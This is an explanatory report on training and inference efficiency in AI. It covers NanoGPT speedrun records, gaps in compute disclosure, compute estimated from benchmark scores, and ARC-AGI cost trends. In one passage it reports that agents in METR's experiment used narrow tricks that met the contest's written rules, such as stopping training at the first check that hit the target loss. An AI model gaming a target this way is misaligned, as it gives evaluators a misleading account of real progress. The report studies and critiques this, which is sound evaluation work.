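AI agents now hold records in both contests. The NanoGPT table lists four records from late 2025 to early 2026 that were each credited jointly to an AI system and a person. One of the systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all four improvements real but fairly shallow, and couldn't tell how much people had guided the systems or how many attempts had failed.

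In June 2026 the AI company Recursive cut the NanoGPT training time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a post collected by Backlist (2026). Its system proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and checks the results, according to SuanNi's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The announcement reports the company's own timing, and a NanoGPT time becomes official only after the maintainer verifies the gain. As of March 2026, the last two improvements on nanochat's leaderboard came from "autoresearch", in which an AI agent experiments with the training code.

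Agents have also set records on a separate NanoGPT track that counts training steps instead of time. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that agents had reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to build on. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* extended the experiment to 153 runs with 18 models.

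METR tested agents on the timed track by starting six models from the 78th record and spending up to $10,000 on each run. Claude Opus 4.8 found a genuine speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated human cost of $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved the same gains for less. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Both models are older than those at the top of Epoch AI's index in September 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current agents can do.

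### Lucky runs and narrow tuning

METR's reruns show that random variation can easily look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to beat the starting record, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final versions. The significance test doesn't fully solve this problem, because it applies to one submission at a time. If a contributor tries 100 versions whose true loss is exactly 3.28, about one should pass by luck. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions in METR's experiment.

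Rerunning the winning entry catches most lucky runs, and public code makes this easy. All the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 entrants in DAWNBench published their code, although the rules didn't require it. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) describes reruns of the top single-machine entries, which nearly always reached the target again in about the same time. Lucky runs matter more for NanoGPT, where contributors now compete over fractions of a second.

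A fixed target also encourages contributors to tune for that target alone. Stanford DAWN found that networks tuned to reach a lower accuracy quickly could become unable to reach a higher one, and recommends setting the target high. The DAWNBench entries were still roughly as accurate as a standard ResNet-50 on about 2,800 new photographs from Flickr, and an entry that the researchers adapted to identify bird species did only 1.87% worse.

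Some of the agents' changes in METR's experiment were much narrower. One stopped training at the first check that reached 3.28, and another stopped updating part of the network just before the target. The contest's maintainer said he would reject both as brittle. He would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but those account for only 50–60% of the agents' measured speedup. Human review therefore removes tricks that satisfy the written rules, but it also makes the records depend partly on one person's judgement.

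Public records also complicate tests of AI models, which may have seen later improvements in their training data. In METR's earlier runs, which started from the 12th record, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled such improvements and applied them. METR discarded those results and started from the 78th record instead, after checking that none of the models knew the improvements that followed it.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

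Jordan tested this by scaling the speedrun's version of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters. For $233, the model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Karpathy's version had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the speedrun at that date was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's run. Most of the gain therefore remained after a 12-fold increase in size, although this is a single comparison on a different test.

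Gundlach finds slightly smaller gains than on the main track in the contest's medium track, where entrants train a model of about 350 million parameters to a loss of 2.92. Most of these gains came from transferring improvements from the main track's smaller model all at once. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's improvements originated in the NanoGPT speedrun, which is further evidence that these improvements work on models of GPT-2's full size.

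The best evidence that ideas from the contest work at much larger scales is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and his collaborators introduced in the third record. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading open models, trained them with it. This shows that Muon works in very large runs, but not how much compute it saves there. Few other ideas from the contest have been tested at that scale. Jordan expects some of them not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as limits on the size of its output values. The 1.5-billion-parameter test predates at least 75 records, so it doesn't show whether the newer methods scale either.

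## Missing compute figures

Most published models come without the hardware and running time that every timed record includes, so their compute figures depend on what the developers chose to report.

Thompson and colleagues made the most complete count of how often these figures are missing. For the 2022 revision of their paper, they reviewed 1,527 papers on twelve benchmark tasks and recorded 785 models. They could estimate hardware burden for 114 models and network operations for 91. Eleven models, all tested on ImageNet, had both, so only 194 of the 785 (25%) had any compute figure.

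| Benchmark | Papers | Models | Hardware burden | Network operations | Models with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image classification) | 309 | 208 | 36 | 80 | 50% |
| MS COCO (object detection) | 277 | 116 | 13 | 7 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 (image classification) | 78 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 70 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| WIDER Face (face detection) | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
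| CIFAR-10 (image generation) | 35 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 11% |
| MPII (human pose) | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 23% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 147 | 41 | 12 | 0 | 29% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 247 | 54 | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| WMT 2014 English–French | 96 | 42 | 14 | 0 | 33% |
| WMT 2014 English–German | 127 | 55 | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Switchboard (speech recognition) | 90 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 39% |

More than half of the models with a compute figure are ImageNet models. On the other benchmarks, 15% of models have one, and no text or speech model was described in enough detail to count its operations. Some authors named their chips but not the training time, so their models' compute can't be estimated from the hardware. Thompson and colleagues limited their analysis to ImageNet, MS COCO and the four text benchmarks. In the earlier version of the paper, they had set aside both CIFAR classification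 benchmarks and speech recognition for lack of data.

The 2022 paper lists a hardware burden for 36 ImageNet models, but its regression of accuracy on hardware burden uses 104. According to an appendix, Thompson and colleagues estimated the missing figures from network operations, using a line fitted to the models that had both measures. Since 80 models had network operations and 11 of those also had a hardware burden, the regression should include 36 + 80 − 11 = 105 models. The paper doesn't explain why it has one fewer. For MS COCO, the regression has the expected 13 + 7 = 20 models. No object detector had both measures, so Thompson and colleagues used the line for image classifiers.

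The conversion line explains 84% of the variation, but it is based on only eleven models. About two thirds of the 104 hardware figures were converted from operation counts. The paper's two ImageNet regressions, one on each measure, therefore share most of their data, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear.

### The gaps in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Models* database has a training compute figure for 38% of its models. Comparing this with the 25% in the 2022 review favors Epoch AI, because it also accepts estimates based on secondhand reports or benchmark scores. Many of the inputs needed to calculate compute directly are missing more often than the compute figures. According to Epoch AI, 64% of models have a parameter count, but only 32% have a hardware type, 23% a number of chips and 15% a training time.

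Epoch AI's documentation gives these shares only for the whole database. The downloadable table records each model's publication date and whether a company, university or other organization developed it, so anyone can calculate the shares by year and type of developer.

Other evidence suggests that the most serious gaps are among the newest commercial models. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a site that publishes research and data on global problems, counted 1,102 notable models in the database. About half had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Compute figures are still more common for notable models than for the others, roughly a third of which have one.

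Some leading models do have estimates, the highest being about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known run in its summary of findings. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index. The ranking doesn't show whether Anthropic used less compute or Epoch AI has no estimate for Anthropic's largest models.

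Epoch AI identifies frontier models by their training compute, so a model without a compute figure can't qualify, however well it performs. A separate column uses a looser standard and marks models that may have used at least 10^23 FLOP.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. According to the report, outsiders can still estimate training compute without these details, but only from much weaker evidence.

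### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Nine indicators concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the duration, the hardware, the supplier of the computers, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

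| Company and model | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer disclose how much compute their final training runs used. The four companies with a single point got it for saying who supplied their computers. Wan and colleagues note that the companies whose models probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least about it.

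Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute that a company doesn't publish. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose the size of their training data and release their models' weights, so anyone can count the parameters. Those two numbers are enough to apply the rule of six, with the usual correction for mixture-of-experts models. Including IBM and Writer, a reasonably direct figure is possible for five of the 13 companies. The other eight include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

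Companies can also stop disclosing compute. AI21 Labs reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. The average score across all topics fell from 58 to 40, though part of that drop reflects stricter indicators and a different set of companies. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled the other six reports. The index covers the main models of May 2025, which are all well behind the best systems of late 2026.

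Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep compute secret because they consider their investment in it a competitive advantage. They also point to IBM's perfect score as evidence that disclosure is largely a choice. But IBM had less to protect. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7–8 million. Their disclosures show that a company can publish these figures, but OpenAI and Google might lose more by doing so.

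### How missing entries change a trend

Missing compute figures bias an efficiency trend when the developers who don't report them are unusually efficient or inefficient, especially if those developers change their reporting practice partway through the period. Figures missing at random would make the trend less precise but wouldn't bias it.

The following entries are invented. Each year, developers A and B both reach the same score threshold with half the compute they needed the year before. A always needs a quarter as much as B. In 2023, A stops reporting its compute. Amounts are in units of 10^20 FLOP.

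| Year | A's compute | B's compute | Record with all entries | Record without A from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 2022 | 32 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| 2023 | 16 (unreported) | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 2024 | 8 (unreported) | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| 2025 | 4 (unreported) | 16 | 4 | 16 |

With all entries, the record falls 16-fold in four years, so the doubling time is 12 months. Without A's last three entries, it falls only fourfold and the doubling time is 24 months. The record also appears unchanged from 2022 to 2024, although both developers were improving at their usual pace.

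A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the reported entries, not just the records, does somewhat better. It gives 12 months with the full data and about 17 months without A's last three entries.

The error depends on when A reports:

- If A never reported at all, the record would fall from 256 to 16, and the doubling time would be correct at 12 months.
- If A began reporting only in 2023, the record would fall from 256 to 4, and the doubling time would be 8 months, which is too fast.

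A longer series reduces the error. Without A's figures, the record is missing two doublings, and that number doesn't grow as long as A stays four times as efficient as B. Over ten years at the same pace, the data would show eight doublings instead of ten, for a doubling time of 15 months. The risk of error is greatest for claims about the last two or three years, when the leading companies have also disclosed least.

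Whether the real bias runs in this direction is uncertain. The companies that have stopped reporting compute train the most capable models, but they don't necessarily need less compute for a given score. If they do, recent efficiency gains are larger than the public data show. The bias may run the other way in older image data, because authors have more reason to report a network's operations when efficiency is its selling point, as Tan and Le did for EfficientNet. The ImageNet models with a figure may therefore be more efficient than those without one.

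*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares benchmark scores among models with known or estimated compute. It leaves out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them, so it may miss part of the progress at the leading companies. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 score higher than older ones with the same compute.

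### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
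4. Check the method by leaving out some of the scores and seeing whether the results remain reasonable.
5. Combine the results with anything known about the developer's computing resources.

In its simplest form, the curve and its inverse are:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steeply scores rise. Suppose m is 25 and k is 2. A model that scores 75% then has an x of 25.55, which corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

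The estimate is most precise in the middle of the curve. With the same invented values, a rise from 50% to 52% means about 10% more compute, while a rise from 95% to 97% means about 80% more. Scores therefore give little information about the best models on easy benchmarks or weak models on hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely do better than guessing. Even in the useful range, a five-point difference corresponds to a 2.6-fold difference in compute at the slope Denain reports. Combining many benchmarks reduces the error from any single score.

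Adding more benchmarks can't correct for a difference in efficiency between the unknown model and the reference models. The curve gives the compute a typical reference model would have needed to reach the score. If the unknown model's developer has better methods and needed only a quarter as much, the estimate will be four times too high. In the invented example, both developers reach the same score in 2025, so a curve based on B's models would assign A 16 units instead of 4. The table would then look complete, but the record would be the same as if A's entry were still missing.

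Such entries can't be used to measure efficiency, because estimating them requires assuming how efficient the model is. Epoch AI warns analysts to exclude them from any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute. To reduce the error when estimating the compute of leading language models from 2024, its staff fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That probably improves the estimates, but it means judging algorithmic efficiency before anyone has measured it.

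Analysts can filter out these entries using the database's column for estimation method. A model can have several methods listed, so the filter should also remove entries that combine benchmark scores with other evidence. The column needs checking first, because it is filled in for 1,449 models, 20 more than have a compute figure. Removing the inferred entries would again leave compute figures missing, mostly for models whose developers disclose the least.

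Inferred figures are more useful for other questions, such as roughly how large the biggest training runs have become. Even then, if a secretive company had better methods, its training runs would look larger than they were.

### Asking for the figures

Machine learning conferences have tried to improve reporting through checklists for authors. Thompson and colleagues mention the checklists of two major conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, but still found few papers outside image classification with enough detail to count operations. At NeurIPS, authors typically had to describe their hardware and training setup, but not state how many FLOP they used, and the organizers didn't strictly enforce even the requirement to describe the setup.

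This account of the NeurIPS rules comes from *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece that Epoch AI researchers published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023. They found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI or NeurIPS in 2021 gave an unambiguous compute figure.

The piece recommends that researchers report the total FLOP of the final training run and the number format. It rejects reporting only training time and hardware, and says that also counting earlier experiments would be more rigorous but harder. Because profilers are unreliable, it also recommends that the developers of PyTorch and similar libraries build in an automatic FLOP count. That would remove the main practical obstacle for academic authors and spare database staff much of the guesswork about utilization and number formats.

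Better tools wouldn't make a company publish a compute figure it wants to keep secret. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that AI companies already know their training compute and could publish it at once. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in September 2026 that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Both companies had scored zero on compute in the 2025 transparency index. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026), writing with Ritchie and another colleague at Our World in Data, calls for a legal duty to publish training compute.

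Companies have a real reason to keep compute figures secret. Competitors could combine a compute figure with a benchmark score to see how efficient a company's methods are, and researchers value the figure for the same reason. Rounding would give companies very little protection, but the figures would still be nearly as useful to researchers. A figure rounded to the nearest power of two is off by at most half a doubling, far less than the uncertainty in most current estimates for these companies.

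### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training time and the compute used in training, for example as a number of FLOP, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Those who release open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act. The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and developers must notify the Commission when a model meets that threshold. None of these provisions requires developers to publish their compute figures, so a figure may be missing from public databases even when the regulator has it.

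President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, covers developers of models above the same threshold. It requires them to publish a report on each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include training compute.

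MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, disclosed their spending on research and development compute in the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings in Hong Kong, according to Epoch AI. These amounts are in money and cover experiments as well as final training runs. Converting them into training compute requires knowing the final run's share of the spending, which varies widely. Wan and colleagues estimate that the final run made up about 20% of the cost of IBM's model and 80% of the cost of Writer's, so assuming the wrong share could make an estimate wrong by a factor of four.

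## Inference compute and cost per task

AlexNet does the same arithmetic for every photograph, so it has one score on ImageNet. The compute a language model uses per question can vary, and its score rises with the amount of text it generates and the number of attempts it makes. A dataset entry for a language model therefore has to pair each score with the inference compute used to reach it.

### When each network had one score

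Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at inference. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy five years later with 18 times less compute per image, a doubling time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50's accuracy three and a half years later with 10 times less, a doubling time of 13 months. From these two comparisons, they cautiously suggest that training and inference efficiency may improve at similar rates. The ShuffleNet in their training table uses only 5.5 times less compute per image than AlexNet, so the 18-fold figure presumably refers to a smaller version.

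Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo surveyed many more image and language models in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021). They estimated energy by dividing a model's operations by the number of operations a chip can do per joule. AlexNet needs 1.42 billion FLOP per photograph for 56.5% top-1 accuracy, while EfficientNet-B1 reaches 79.1% with 1.40 billion. They count a multiply-add as two operations, so their FLOP figure for EfficientNet-B1 is twice Tan and Le's. The most accurate network in the survey scored 90.2% but needed 1,040 billion FLOP.

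Desislavov and colleagues found that record-setting models usually need a lot of compute, but that models with similar accuracy that use far less compute follow within a couple of years. Anyone willing to wait could therefore get rising accuracy with little growth in energy use. Their estimates assume that chips run at peak speed, so actual energy use was probably higher.

### One model, many scores

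Running a language model takes only the forward pass, so the rule of six shrinks to a rule of two:

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens processed

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, made the number of tokens something a user can choose. An early demonstration came from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first of these, ARC-AGI-1, a system has to work out the rule behind an unfamiliar visual puzzle and draw the answer on a grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the same 100 puzzles:

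| | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using 170 times as many tokens roughly halved the error rate, a drop of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. ARC Prize has since required a measure of efficiency alongside scores. Its leaderboard plots score against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different reasoning levels. These lines typically flatten as spending rises.

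How much extra reasoning helps depends on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives results for a small Chinese model released on 31 July 2026. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the model's score from 84.0% to 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, but from 46.0% to 61.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Higher effort can even make a run cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the system has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares effort levels under two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning:

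| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

This is likely because a model that understands a game early needs fewer moves to finish it. The harness made a bigger difference than the effort level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar finding with an earlier model. An entry therefore also has to record the harness and its settings, or two runs of one model can look like runs of two different models.

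### Who can enter a cost

ARC Prize staff choose which models to test for the main leaderboard. Commercial models must come from services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. Staff calculate costs from a single run at retail prices, not from what the provider pays to run the model. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, although every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than that.

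Independent developers can ask ARC Prize to verify a score if they publish their full solution and it runs within 12 hours. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it verifies.

A second table, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, is open to submissions from anyone through GitHub, and most of its scores are self-reported. In May 2026 a system called DreamTeam scored 38.1% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $18,000. By mid-July another, baseline1, had scored 99.0% for $400. The cost column isn't labeled as per run or per puzzle. Most entries are evidently totals for a run, but the $4 listed for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro may be the cost of one puzzle.

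A yearly competition on Kaggle, a data science contest site, supplies a third set of entries under strict compute limits. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

### The price of 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1

The o3 preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash give two dated prices for scoring at least 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The o3 preview cost $26 per puzzle on 20 December 2024. DeepSeek's model cost $0.02 per puzzle 588 days later, at the effort level that scored 89.0%. The yearly rate of fall is:

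(26 ÷ 0.02)^(365/588) = 1,300^0.62 ≈ 86

The price of this score therefore fell about 86-fold a year. Because the $0.02 figure is rounded, the true rate could be from 75-fold to 102-fold. It could also be higher, since DeepSeek's model passed the threshold even at low effort, presumably for less money.

The starting price is much less certain. OpenAI never released that version of o3, so ARC Prize had to price it at o1-pro's rates from March 2025, then switched to o3-pro's rate of $80 per million tokens in December 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the successor benchmark, lists the cheaper run at $200 per puzzle. Starting from $200 would raise the yearly rate from 86 to about 300, with no change in the compute either model used.

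One row of ARC Prize's own results still seems to use the old price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens on a public set of 400 puzzles, or about $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80. At $80, each puzzle would have cost $22 instead of the listed $167.

The choice of threshold matters even more. DeepSeek's $0.02 run also beat the 87.5% that the o3 preview reached with 1,024 attempts, so at that threshold the price fell from $4,560 to $0.02, or about 2,100-fold a year. Most of the difference between the 86-fold and 2,100-fold yearly rates comes from how wasteful the o3 preview's run was. AlexNet's unnecessary epochs also inflate the training record, though far less.

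Familiarity with the test may also explain part of the fall. ARC Prize has to send these puzzles to the companies' servers and accepts that some may leak over time. But prices have fallen quickly on newer puzzles too. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per puzzle in December 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% for $0.04 per puzzle, a 48-fold fall in price.

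### Epoch AI's price records

Epoch AI measured price falls across six benchmarks in a 2025 study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. Its staff set each threshold at the score of a well-known model, listed successive models that reached it at a lower price per token, and fitted a trend to the logarithms of the prices. For GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the records were:

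| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Epoch AI highlights the fitted line's fall of 40-fold a year, while the prices of the first and last models give about 26-fold. Nearly all of the fall happened before June 2024, and the record low price hardly changed over the next seven months.

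Depending on the benchmark and score threshold, the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The 900-fold figure seems to come from matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, a trend based on only four models over seven months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

These are prices per token, so they don't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses per answer. That mattered little for the models in the table above, but reasoning models can generate far more text than their predecessors. Token use can also fall quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI comparison in which o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with 5 million.

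Prices fall much more slowly when researchers don't hold the score fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, combined prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with Epoch AI's records and 62 other observations from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones. Both took longer than a year to halve because the models in each tier were also improving.

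### The Price of Progress

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI and multiplied the tokens by the lowest price on offer at each date. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes current prices but doesn't make its historical ones easy to get, so they recovered those from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

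log(cost of benchmark) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × date

The middle term adjusts for how well each model did, so c gives the price trend at a fixed score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They cover GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and a test of fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified):

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware adjustment |
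|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why these rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out 2023, and have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Their rates still vary with the score, from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models on GPQA Diamond to 31-fold for the strongest.

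The last two columns are meant to isolate the effect of better methods. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the hardware. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices then leaves a price decline of about threefold a year. The divisor seems slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of the source they cite refers to performance per dollar improving 30%, a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, the results would be 3.5 and 3.6.

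The selection of models makes a larger difference. When every open-weight model is included, the price on GPQA Diamond falls only 1.2-fold a year before the hardware adjustment, and the interval of 0.6 to 2.4 includes no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably point out that developers also optimize for speed and other abilities, but this means the threefold figure describes the models with the lowest prices for their scores on these benchmarks, not the typical model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless gives the GPQA Diamond figure of 3.2 half the weight in its estimate of AI efficiency progress.

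While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Higher spending explains much of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, where scores rose about half as fast at a constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues published their data and code, but others who want to extend the series need evaluators to report token counts and prices. The researchers urge more evaluators to do so.

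Some newer cost comparisons are available only in summary. For example, Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis coding index at less than half the cost per task.

### Why a price is not a FLOP count

A provider can change its price without changing the model. Epoch AI's price records for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, begin with OpenAI cutting the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens. Later in the series, the price of Llama 2-7B falls from $0.20 to $0.13 in under five months. Both cuts count as progress in the trend, although neither model needed less computation.

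Open-weight models show how loosely price follows compute, because their parameter counts are public. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, prices in Epoch AI's table from July to September 2024 work out as follows:

| Model | Price per million tokens | FLOP per million tokens | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.50 | 8.1 × 10^17 | 2.3 × 10^17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.72 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^17 |
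| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 0.75 × 10^17 |

A dollar bought three times as much arithmetic from the largest model as from the smallest. An H100 rented for about $3 an hour, the rate in nanochat's 2026 runs, can do 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at peak speed, five times what a dollar bought from the largest model.

Some of that gap is the provider's margin and some is idle capacity, but much of it comes from how models generate text. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, and for each new token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. Providers serve many users in one batch so that they share each fetch. A fuller batch makes each token cheaper without reducing its FLOP. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million tokens read by GPT-5.2 and $14 per million written, according to The Decoder's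 *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The arithmetic per token is about the same for both, and the need to write tokens one at a time helps explain the difference in price.

Subsidies can push token prices below cost. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a subsidized price above zero is harder to detect.

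Converting prices or token counts to FLOP is mostly guesswork for closed models, because their parameter counts are hidden. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize called this a roughly 390-fold "efficiency improvement" over the o3 preview's best run, in a post that Willison quotes. At the $168 per million output tokens that The Decoder lists, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 tokens. The o3 preview used 57 million, so the number of tokens fell at least 800-fold, about twice as much as the price. The fall in FLOP could be larger or smaller than either, depending on the sizes of the two models. OpenAI also charged 12 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 Pro as for GPT-5.2, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference reflects extra computation.

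### Cheap models with expensive training

A small model can be cheap to run because its developer spent more on training it. The developer may train it on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only cost. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, names this as a major reason small models have improved. The developer may also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one.

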